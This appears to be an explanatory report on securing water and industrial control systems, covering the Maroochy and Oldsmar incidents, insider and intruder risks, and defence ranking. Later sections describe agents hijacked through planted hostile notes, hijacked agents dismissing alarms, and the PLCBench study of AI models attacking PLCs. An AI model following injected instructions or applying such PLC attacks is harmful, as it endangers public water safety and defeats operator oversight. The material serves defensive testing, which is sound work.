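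The attacker was Vitek Boden, who had spent about two years as site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed the system. He resigned in December 1999 and applied for a job with the council, which rejected him in January. He then drove around the district with a laptop, a two-way radio and one of the contractor's pumping-station computers, and sent commands using the identities of real stations.

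Mr Yager, an investigator from Hunter Watertech, recorded the radio traffic and found that the false messages carried the number of pumping station 14. The station was working properly and showed no sign of tampering. Yager gave it a new number, so any later message from "14" had to be false. The intruder responded by using a different number.

Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* quotes Tripcony, who helped run the system. At about 11 one night, an engineer was changing settings at pumping stations and saw someone changing them back. After this had gone on for half an hour, the staff were convinced they had an intruder. They calculated that the attacker had to be within 40 kilometres, and private investigators watched the roads for Boden's car.

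On the evening of 23 April, someone disabled the alarms at four stations. Police stopped Boden at about 10 pm and found the equipment in his car. The laptop's records matched the attack times Yager had logged. Abrams and Weiss attribute the arrest to a chance traffic stop in their overview, but in their detailed account Boden was already under surveillance, which fits Tripcony's version better. However, Tripcony remembers the final intrusion happening at about 6.30 in the morning.

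The attacks released 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, and killed marine life. That was about 2% of the sewage the system handled on an average day, so an attacker didn't need to control much of the system to do serious damage.

The defendant was found guilty on 30 counts and sentenced to two years, according to Queensland Judgments. In May 2002, the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions but left the sentence in place, although Abrams and Weiss describe his appeal as rejected.

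Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on Maroochy calls the case an insider attack, and Abrams and Weiss call Boden an insider who never worked for the organisation he attacked. Both labels fit his knowledge, since witnesses testified that the intruder probably knew the system better than the council's own technical staff. But he no longer had authorised access and had to come within radio range, so during the attacks he was an outside physical attacker with an insider's expertise. He used stolen equipment in place of authorised access, which worked because the pumping stations acted on messages in the right format without checking who had sent them.

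The contractor should have recovered its equipment when Boden left. Radio messages with authentication codes would also have helped, provided the council could cancel the key stored in any missing device. A fence around each pumping station would have made no difference, and neither would cancelling Boden's password, because he didn't need one. Abrams and Weiss report that Robert Stringfellow, the council's former chief engineer for water and sewage, also concluded that SCADA systems must record every command and every access to a device, especially from remote sites. Such a log might have shortened the staff's weeks-long search for a technical fault.

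### The disputed Oldsmar incident

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The chemical is used to control acidity, but high concentrations cause burns. A second Idaho National Laboratory *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) treats the event as an attack by someone who controlled the operator's screen remotely. In this account, the operator had noticed the cursor move at 8 am but thought a supervisor was checking the system. When the setting changed at 1.30 pm, staff corrected it immediately.

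That version is now in doubt. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the FBI was "not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion caused the incident. Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, went further than the FBI's statement, telling a conference that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and that the operator had probably caused the change at the keyboard. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) reports that the local sheriff's office still considered its investigation open.

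An early analysis by WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, suggested a typing error. An employee who meant to change 100 to 111 might have left the two old zeros in place, producing 11,100. This would explain the odd number, but it doesn't rule out a break-in. Oldsmar is best classified as "cause unknown" and shouldn't be counted as a confirmed remote attack.

The main safeguards are the same in each version. City officials told Connecticut Public (2021) that acidity alarms throughout the system would have detected the change even if the operator had missed it. Plant officials estimated that the altered water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply. In the EASI model's terms, the plant had independent detection and at least a day to respond.

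A limit in the controller could also have rejected 11,100, whoever entered it. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the plant's groundwater varied and operators needed a wide range of settings, so a narrow fixed limit might have blocked legitimate changes. A limit on the size of a single change would be more practical. The plant's staff shared passwords, so individual accounts would have helped the investigators. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Florida Hack Exposes Danger to Water Systems* (2021), the official advisory after the incident warned about both corrupt insiders and outside attackers, leaving the type of attacker open.

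### What the incident counts measure

For years, security specialists assumed that insiders caused about 70% of security problems. Byres and Lowe, in *The Myths and Facts behind Cyber Security Risks for Industrial Control Systems* (2004), tested this against a database of incidents at industrial sites, which had 34 usable cases after they removed seven suspected hoaxes. Of the 13 cases from 1982 to 2000, 38% came from insiders, 31% were accidents and 31% came from outsiders. From 2001 to 2003, outsiders accounted for 70% and insiders for only 5%.

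The old rule and the 38% figure are compatible. Automation World's *Hackers Step Up SCADA Attacks* quotes Byres applying the 70% figure to accidents and employee misconduct together, and those two categories make up 69% of the earlier cases, so much of the "insider threat" was accidental.

The fall in the insider share rests on very few cases, a drop from five to one. Process Engineering's *Beating the hackers* later gave different shares from the same database, with insiders at 15% at the end of 2001 and 2% shortly afterwards. Both versions show the rise in outside attacks, but the earlier insider share depends on which cases the database contained at the time. Many of the later outside incidents were computer worms that spread automatically and reached industrial systems by chance, so they reveal little about people who want to sabotage a plant.

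Recent figures come from larger samples but measure different things. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 professionals for the SANS Institute. Of these, 22% reported an incident in their industrial systems during the past year, and half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) attributes 95% of data breaches in manufacturing to outsiders and 5% to insiders.

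| Source | What it counts | Outside | Inside | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byres and Lowe, 1982–2000 | 13 industrial incidents | 31% | 38% | Very few cases |
| Byres and Lowe, 2001–2003 | About 20 industrial incidents | 70% | 5% | Includes worms that hit plants by chance |
| Christopher, 2025 | Roughly 70 organisations with an incident | 50% | No comparable figure | Voluntary survey with overlapping categories |
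| Verizon, 2026 | 2,713 data breaches in manufacturing | 95% | 5% | Excludes sabotage that exposes no data |

Each source probably misses many insiders. A company can dismiss an employee quietly, and it may never learn that a wrong setting was deliberate. Ransomware is harder to miss because the attacker demands a ransom. Verizon also warns that reporting rules affect the data. In its healthcare data, 19% of breaches involve insiders, and staff errors are among the most common causes. Hospitals may make more such errors than factories, or they may have to report more of them.

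None of these sources gives a separate figure for intruders who come to the site. Byres and Lowe found that direct physical access was the entry point in 3 of 14 internal incidents (21%), but those involved insiders. When a thief cuts a cable or an arsonist burns one, the incident usually appears in police statistics rather than cybersecurity reports, so the low count of physical attacks in those reports is not evidence that such attacks are rare.

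### If most attackers are remote

Recent data support the claim that most attackers now work over a network, and one could therefore object that insiders and intruders are a distraction. Verizon's 95% would remain a majority unless under-reporting were extreme, and outside access was also the most common type of incident in Christopher's survey. A plant with a controller exposed to the internet should disconnect it from the internet before spending money on better fencing.

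The objection is weaker as advice on what to do next. A remote attacker who steals a password gains an insider's access, so narrow permissions, two-person approval and independent logs protect against both insiders and remote attackers. These controls are therefore worth having even if the owner trusts every employee. Fences and guards don't stop remote attackers, so their value depends much more on whether the owner expects an attacker to come to the site.

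With 95 breaches by outsiders for every five by insiders, the average insider breach would have to do 19 times as much damage for the two groups to cause equal losses. No published data settles whether insiders in plants are that much more harmful. Remote attackers can cause long outages without understanding the industrial process. The SANS Institute reports that many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025 hit the login systems and servers that plants depend on, without touching a controller.

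The mix of attackers also varies between plants and changes as defences improve. A dosing station with no outside connection faces few remote attackers, but the lack of a connection does not reduce the danger from its staff or from anyone who can climb the fence. If the waterworks closes its last remote connection, insiders and intruders will make up a larger share of the remaining risk, even though neither group has grown.

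### What changes when the plant has an agent

An agent can give an insider more authority than their job does. A laboratory technician at the waterworks who can't change the chlorine dose can still influence it through the agent by entering a false note in the maintenance log or reporting false laboratory results, which would look like ordinary work. An operator with permission to give the agent tasks could ask it for a harmful proposal and later blame the agent.

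The agent can also undo the separation of duties. Suppose the waterworks requires one person to propose a dose and another to check it against the laboratory results. If both ask the same agent, anyone who corrupts that agent controls both the proposal and the check. The second person should therefore read the laboratory results directly. An agent that can search every document and answers any employee's question can also bypass limits on who may read what. The harness should limit each answer to documents that the person asking could open without the agent.

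An agent can shorten an intruder's path. In the fictional plant, someone who wanted to change a dose had to get through the fence and the door. If a level sensor stands on a tank outside the building, an intruder can falsify it without going through the door, and the steel cage no longer matters. The probability of interruption returns to 0.5 if tampering with the sensor takes longer than the guards need to respond. If it takes less time, the probability is zero.

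The harm, however, now comes after the intruder has left, because the agent must first read the false level, the operator must accept its proposal, and the water must reach customers. The waterworks can use that time by linking its physical and digital alarms. An alarm at the tank's fence could make conventional software mark the sensors inside as unreliable and block the agent's proposals until someone has inspected the sensors. An intruder could trigger this block on purpose, so the plant must be able to run safely without the agent.

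Some owners may also want an agent to sort alarms or watch camera images. Sandia's definition of detection includes a correct judgement that the alarm is real. A hijacked agent that dismissed every alarm would therefore reduce the probability of interruption to zero, even with every sensor working. An agent could safely add alarms to the guards' list or reorder it, but a person should decide which ones to dismiss.

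A hijacked agent has all three advantages that the IAEA attributes to insiders. Its credentials give it access, its owner's permissions give it authority, and the documents it can read give it knowledge. It most resembles what the IAEA calls an unwitting insider, someone an attacker exploits without their realizing it. However, the guidance is about people, and some of its measures have no equivalent for software.

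| Control | Malicious employee | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | May reveal a grudge, debts or a false work history | Can cover the supplier and the model's files, but not what the agent will read tomorrow |
| Fear of discovery | Deters many people | Doesn't deter the agent, and the attacker may be in another country |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the harm, but colleagues may lend their access | Limit the harm, and the owner can tighten them for each task |
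| Two-person approval | Works if the two people judge independently | Works if both approvers are people |
| Independent logs | Help to identify the person | Show what the agent did, but not always who hijacked it |
| Removing access | May take days if the person has keys and equipment | Can take seconds if the owner knows every key the agent holds |

Background checks are more useful for employees than for agents, because an employee who is trustworthy one day is very likely to be trustworthy the next. An agent that has passed every test can start serving an attacker after reading one document, then return to normal when the session ends. The owner therefore has to check the agent's actions each time, however good its record is.

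An agent also makes collusion easier. Two employees who plan sabotage have to find and trust each other, and either may report the other. An attacker who hijacks several copies of one agent with the same document avoids both problems. An agent's approval therefore shouldn't count as one of the two required for a dangerous action.

In other respects, an agent is easier to control than a person. Its owner can test it on thousands of invented cases, record everything it reads, restore an earlier copy after an attack, and remove its access without raising questions of employment law. The operator at the waterworks would find it much easier to suspend the agent on mere suspicion than to suspend a colleague, and could set the dose by hand until someone had checked the logs.

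## Putting a plant's defences in order and testing them

A waterworks that can afford one improvement this year may have to choose between guarding against its own staff and guarding against strangers. Dividing damage by effort helps to rank entry points, but it ignores how often each kind of attacker is likely to try. The expected yearly loss takes this into account:

$$L = \sum_k a_k\, s_k\, d_k$$

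For each type of attacker $k$, $a_k$ is the expected number of attempts a year, $s_k$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $d_k$ is the damage if it does. *Understanding the Consequences of Exploiting Water Sector Vulnerabilities* similarly divides a water utility's risk into the likelihood of an attack, vulnerability and consequences. US law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks. WaterISAC's *Tip of the Week* (2026) advises them to record likelihood, consequences and existing safeguards.

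### Two sites with the same loss

Suppose two waterworks use the same dosing agent. Site 1 is a large plant with good fences and many contractors. Site 2 is a small, unstaffed plant beside a public road, and only a few long-serving operators can log in to it. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A successful attack causes 100 units of damage at either site. Without further defences, an insider's attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 and an intruder's with probability 0.3.

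| | Insider attempts a year | Intruder attempts a year | Insider loss | Intruder loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Site 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Each owner is considering three defences. Fence alarms and locked cabinets do little to stop insiders, who have badges and keys. Two-person approval of dose changes does little to stop an intruder who goes straight to the controller. The third defence is a hardwired limit that keeps the dosing pump between a minimum and a maximum rate, whoever sends the command. Attackers can still cut the pump's power or push the dose to the edge of the permitted range.

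A defence multiplies the chance of success by a number between 0 and 1, and a lower number means better protection.

| Defence | Multiplier for insiders | Multiplier for intruders | Saving at site 1 | Saving at site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence alarms and locked cabinets | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 4.83 |
| Two-person approval | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.26 | 1.02 |
| Hardwired dose limit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

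At site 1, two-person approval removes 70% of the insider loss and 10% of the intruder loss, which saves 0.7 × 6.0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 4.26 units a year. It is the best purchase at site 1 and the worst at site 2, and the fence alarms rank the opposite way. Both sites have the same total loss of 6.6, so an owner who looked only at that figure would have no reason to treat them differently.

The hardwired limit comes second at both sites, but it would come first at many plants between these extremes. If $I$ is the insider loss and $O$ the intruder loss, the limit saves $0.6I + 0.6O$, two-person approval saves $0.7I + 0.1O$, and the fence alarms save $0.05I + 0.8O$. The limit therefore saves the most when $I$ is between about $0.36O$ and $5O$. Below that range the fence alarms save the most, and above it two-person approval does.

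The limit is also the best second purchase at both sites. Once site 1 has two-person approval, its remaining loss is 2.34, which the limit would reduce by 1.40 and fence alarms by only 0.52. Once site 2 has fence alarms, its remaining loss is 1.77, which the limit would reduce by 1.06 and two-person approval by 0.52. In each case, the specialised defence bought first has already removed most of the loss it is good at preventing.

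These second savings assume that the multipliers stay the same when defences are combined, which may not be true. An engineer with the cabinet key might be able to rewire the limit, and two-person approval would not catch this because the engineer never submits a dose. If this raised the limit's multiplier for insiders to 0.9, buying the limit second at site 1 would save only 0.50, slightly less than the 0.52 from the fence alarms. The owner should find out who can disable a defence before estimating how well it works.

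### Adding remote attackers and costs

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised its default yearly likelihood of a cyberattack on a water system's process controls to 1.0 in *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2021). On that basis, if each site expects one remote attempt a year and 5% of attempts succeed (an invented rate), the yearly loss rises by 5 units to 11.6.

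The fence has no effect on remote attackers. Two-person approval multiplies their success by 0.6, because a thief with one password needs a second, though an attacker who controls the plant's gateway can bypass the approval screen. The hardwired limit again multiplies success by 0.4. A fourth option, closing unneeded remote connections, multiplies remote attackers' success by 0.2 and has no effect on other attackers. The costs below are also invented and use the same units as the damage.

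| Defence, if bought first | Saving at site 1 | Saving at site 2 | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired dose limit | 6.96 | 6.96 | 0.5 |
| Two-person approval | 6.26 | 3.02 | 1.5 |
| Closing remote connections | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.5 |
| Fence alarms and locked cabinets | 0.78 | 4.83 | 1.0 |

The limit now ranks first at both sites. Even before costs are counted, it ranks first at both once the remote loss exceeds about 1.5 units.

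After each purchase, the owner recalculates the savings and stops when no remaining defence saves more than it costs. Both sites buy the limit and then close their remote connections. Next, site 1 buys two-person approval, which costs 1.5 and saves another 1.86, and site 2 buys the fence alarms, which cost 1.0 and save another 1.93. Neither site has reason to buy the fourth defence at these prices.

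A cheaper version of a defence can change that. If site 2 required a second person only for large dose changes, the yearly cost might fall from 1.5 to 0.3. Full approval would still save 0.37 units there, and the cheaper version could be worth buying even if it saved slightly less. The costs should also include lost service, such as the hours when a hardwired maximum stops operators from adding extra chlorine to treat real contamination.

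### Choosing when the frequencies are uncertain

Few waterworks have enough history to tell one insider attempt in ten years from one in thirty. EPA's 2024 edition of the same guidance replaced most of its single estimates of likelihood with order-of-magnitude ranges. Suppose each frequency in the two-attacker example could be off by a factor of about three in either direction. The loss from insiders at site 1 could then be between about 1 and 100 times the loss from intruders. The hardwired limit would be best at the lower end of that range, and two-person approval would be best at the upper end.

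One way to choose a defence is to compare how far each could fall short of the best one. An owner who doesn't know whether a plant is more like site 1 or site 2 could lose up to 3.81 units of savings by choosing two-person approval, 3.48 by choosing the fence alarms, or 0.87 by choosing the limit. If the owner is willing to give a probability that the plant is like site 1, the limit has the highest expected saving when that probability is between about 21% and 91%.

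A defence that works against every attacker is therefore a good choice when the frequencies are uncertain and it is nearly as effective as the specialised ones. But with a multiplier of 0.8, the limit would save only 1.32 at either site, less than the expected saving of either specialised defence at even odds. A specialised defence is also better when there is strong evidence about the attacker, such as repeated break-ins at the same fence.

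Game theory offers some support for caution about unknown insiders. *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats* (Chen, Chen and Hong, 2022) models a contest between a defender, an outside attacker and an insider. If the attacker takes over resources at rate $\alpha$ and the defender recovers them at rate $\beta$, the share under the attacker's control settles at $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Malicious insiders left the defender worse off than careless ones, but careless ones called for more active defence and were more likely to take risks. The paper recommends relatively high levels of monitoring and defence when the defender does not know which kind of insider is present. The model concerns stolen data and rests on assumed cost functions, so it supports the general approach but cannot be used to calculate figures for a waterworks.

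### Security levels and zones

IEC 62443, the main series of international standards for industrial security, offers another way to choose. The owner divides the plant into zones of equipment with the same security requirements and identifies the controlled connections between them, called conduits. At the waterworks, the agent's host could be in an office zone, the PLC and operator screens in a control zone, and the separate chlorine analyser in a safety zone. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) explains that the strongest controls belong in the conduits, where they can limit the spread of an attack. The conduit from the office zone to the control zone might accept only a number within the permitted dose range.

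Each zone or conduit then gets a target security level, which depends on the attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a violation casually or by accident | An operator who mistypes a dose |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | A vandal with a downloaded program |
| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources, industrial skills and moderate motivation | An experienced criminal group |
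| 4 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, extended resources, industrial skills and high motivation | A state's sabotage team |

Real attackers do not always fit one row. Vitek Boden, who attacked the Maroochy sewage system, had few resources but expert knowledge of the system and a strong motive. The levels also do not separate insiders from outsiders, the distinction that reversed the ranking at sites 1 and 2.

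The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) expresses a zone's security level as seven numbers, one each for authentication, permissions, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response and availability. In one of its examples, the levels are (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), so that zone, like much of a plant, needs strong authentication but little secrecy. Old equipment that cannot meet a requirement can still pass if the owner compensates with another measure, such as a gateway in front of a controller that cannot check passwords.

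Someone still has to decide how to meet the target level. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) points out that a level does not select the rules for a conduit, such as which account may send which command. In the two-attacker example, site 1's best first purchase was two-person approval of dangerous actions, but the standard requires this only at level 4 for permissions, so the site could meet level 3 without it. Some products also lack it. *IEC 62443 FR*, the compliance table for the SCADA product WinCC OA, marks dual approval as "Fail", so an owner who wants it may have to build it outside the product.

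A hardwired limit is difficult to place on this scale because it is mainly a safety measure. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) notes that security levels do not correspond simply to the integrity levels that safety engineers use. The limit could greatly reduce the damage from an attack without helping the zone meet any requirement on authentication or data flow.

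A 2015 draft of the standard tried to calculate the target level from a risk score, and Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, found serious faults in the method. The draft's example rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied them to get a risk $R$, and set the target level at

$$\min\left\{4,\ \left\lfloor \frac{R}{4} - \frac{1}{4} \right\rfloor\right\}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Ratings from 1 to 5 show only an order, so an impact of 4 need not be twice as bad as an impact of 2, and their product has no clear meaning. Braband shows that in typical scoring schemes of this kind, scenarios with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand. The formula also produces one number where the standard needs seven.

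The simple damage-to-effort scores for the waterworks have the same weakness. Expected loss avoids it, because attempts per year, probabilities and sums of money can be meaningfully multiplied. Expected loss is still open to Braband's other complaint, that such calculations can suggest more accuracy than their inputs justify. For example, savings of 4.26 and 3.96 are effectively equal if the owner guessed the multipliers.

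Braband's alternative starts with level 1 for all seven requirements. The owner examines each attack scenario, raises only the levels that would help against it, then rechecks every scenario. A plant can combine this method with expected loss by using the levels to set a minimum for each zone and the expected savings to decide what to buy first.

### From an accepted command to a lasting effect

Tests can replace some of the guesses about whether attacks will succeed, if they measure the right outcome. A model that refuses a hostile instruction in words may still act on it, and a dangerous plan may fail before it reaches the equipment. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success separately for planning and for the physical result. If 20 of 200 hostile notes made the waterworks agent propose a dangerous dose, but only four led to badly treated water, the success rate would be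 10% for planning and 2% for the physical result. The difference would show how much the operator and the later safeguards contributed.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this progression on real industrial controllers (PLCs). It used a hardware-in-the-loop rig, in which a PLC controls a simulated process. The simulation sends the PLC sensor readings, and the PLC's commands change the simulated tanks and heaters, so nothing can physically overflow or burn.

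Five AI models each had three attempts at every combination of four commercial PLCs and four processes, 240 runs in total. Each model could reach the PLC over the network and was told which harmful state to produce, but was not told the PLC's protocol or program. Each run was limited to 100 actions and one hour. A separate program scored the runs from network and process records, not from the models' own reports.

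| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 |
| Read valid data | 142 |
| Wrote a value that the PLC accepted | 141 |
| Wrote a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the full target state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Counting a run as a success once the new value was accepted would have given 141 successes, nearly twice the number of lasting effects. An accepted value might not last because the PLC's program could overwrite it, or the automatic controls could push the process back. In the most difficult process, the attacker had to overfill one of four connected tanks while keeping another about half full. Of the 33 runs that changed a relevant value in that process, 11 achieved a lasting effect, compared with 25 of 34 for a single tank.

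GPT 5.5, the best model, achieved a lasting effect in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, while the other four models together did so in 37 of 97. A plant's owner should therefore not rely on an attacker failing after the PLC accepts a command, especially since newer models have come out. The overall success rate of 31% also underestimates the threat from an attacker who can choose the best model, because GPT 5.5 succeeded in 79% of its runs.

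Unfamiliar protocols stopped many runs early. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the four PLCs with a software version that used one common protocol, all 60 runs changed a relevant value, and half achieved a lasting effect. They conclude that an obscure protocol slows attackers but is not a lasting barrier.

More detailed process readings also helped the attackers. In 90 matched pairs of runs, the share of attacks that went from a relevant change to a lasting effect rose from 44% to 64%. An agent that needs detailed readings should therefore not automatically get permission to write to the controller. The waterworks agent has no such permission, so it could safely receive better readings as long as it still sends its proposals to an operator.

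A hardwired limit can leave a gap for attackers if it triggers only after the harmful range begins. In the single tank, automatic recovery began at 90% full, but the harmful range in the test began at 85%, so an attacker could aim for a level between the two. Similarly, a dose limit set only to prevent extreme poisoning could fail to trigger when the water is already unsafe.

PLCBench does not show how often attacks on working plants would succeed. The models started with a connection to the controller, the processes were simplified simulations, and no operators could step in. Zhou and colleagues suggest defences, including checks on individual commands and independent safety mechanisms, but did not test them.

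### Running a test at the waterworks

CISA and its partners recommend testing first on simple equipment, then on realistic non-production systems such as a hardware-in-the-loop rig, and only then in production. The waterworks could connect a spare PLC to a simulated tank and run a copy of the agent with fake documents and passwords. Testers could then try a dangerous dose without affecting anyone's water. Virtual controllers are faster and good enough for tests that do not depend on a physical effect.

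PLCBench also shows how to check the rig. Before the experiment, PLCBench ran each process for an hour without an attack to make sure it stayed normal, then ran a prepared attack that was known to work. If such an attack fails on the waterworks' rig with the defences off, a later failure with them on doesn't show that the defences stopped it. The testers should also restore the PLC, the simulated tank and the agent's memory after every attempt, so that one attack cannot affect the next.

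Starting every test outside the plant would say little about insiders or stolen passwords, so the testers need several starting positions.

| Starting position | What the tester tries | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the fence, with no access | To reach a dummy controller cabinet | Alarms, locks and the guards' response |
| A technician's valid login | To influence the dose through the maintenance log | The agent and checks on its proposals |
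| An operator's valid login | To get a dangerous dose accepted | Two-person approval and dose limits |
| Control of the agent's output | To cause harm with the agent's tools | Safeguards outside the model |

Testers who control the agent's output can find out what a hijacked agent could do without first finding a successful injection, even if nobody has yet hijacked the current model. The physical test needs more care because guards may respond with force, so someone has to supervise it and be able to call it off.

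Testers should know how the defences work and be free to change their approach after each failure, since a real attacker may do the same. *SoK* recommends repeating each case and counting it as a success for the attacker if any attempt succeeds. In PLCBench, GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once in each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, but succeeded in all three attempts in only nine, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence of safety.

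The system under test should never grade itself. At the waterworks, the score should come from the simulated chlorine level and the PLC's records. If another model has to judge some results, a person should check a sample of them, and *SoK* suggests 10% to 20%.

A defence also has to let normal work continue. Liu and colleagues want tests to report completed ordinary tasks, false stops, delays and recovery as well as blocked attacks. The waterworks agent makes about 720 proposals in 30 days, so a check that wrongly blocks 2% of them would interrupt the operators about 14 times a month, and they might soon look for a way to switch the check off.

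Some attacks will succeed, so the waterworks also needs to know how quickly it can contain them. *SoK* measures this as the time from the start of an incident until an automatic switch or a person contains it, and recommends regular drills with harmless incidents. Staff could place a marked false note in the test system's log and time how long someone takes to notice it, suspend the agent and set the dose by hand.

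The slowest drills matter more than the average. Suppose treated water takes two hours to reach the first customers, and nine drills take 10 minutes each but a tenth, on a night shift, takes three hours. The average is only 27 minutes, but if a real attack took as long to handle as the night-shift drill, people would already have been drinking the water for an hour.

The results can then help improve the ranking. Suppose 20 different attacks all succeed with the hardwired limit switched off, and eight still succeed with it on. The measured multiplier is 0.4, but with so few attacks the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.64. In the two-attacker example, the limit's saving at site 1 could therefore be from about 2.4 to 5.3 units, which is too wide a range to show whether the limit is better than two-person approval. Testing more attacks would narrow the range, but would not show how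 often insiders or intruders are likely to try one.

### Signs of a failed assessment

Any of these signs is a good reason to repeat at least part of the work:

- The assessment uses one generic "attacker", so nobody can tell whether the order of defences would change for an insider.
- A small change in a guessed frequency reverses the ranking, but the report presents the order as certain.
- Testers counted refusals or accepted commands and never measured the effect on the process.
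- Every test began outside the network, with no valid login.
- All the attacks failed, and nobody checked whether they would have worked with the defences switched off.
- Testers used a fixed list of attacks from before the plant installed its current defences.
- The agent, or a monitor that relies on the same model and data, judged its own performance.
- Nobody counted false stops, so an agent that refused every task would have passed.
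- The report gives no containment time, or gives only an average.
- The plant has since changed its model, tools or contractors without repeating the tests that the change affects.
- Months later, nobody is responsible for fixing the faults that the testers found.
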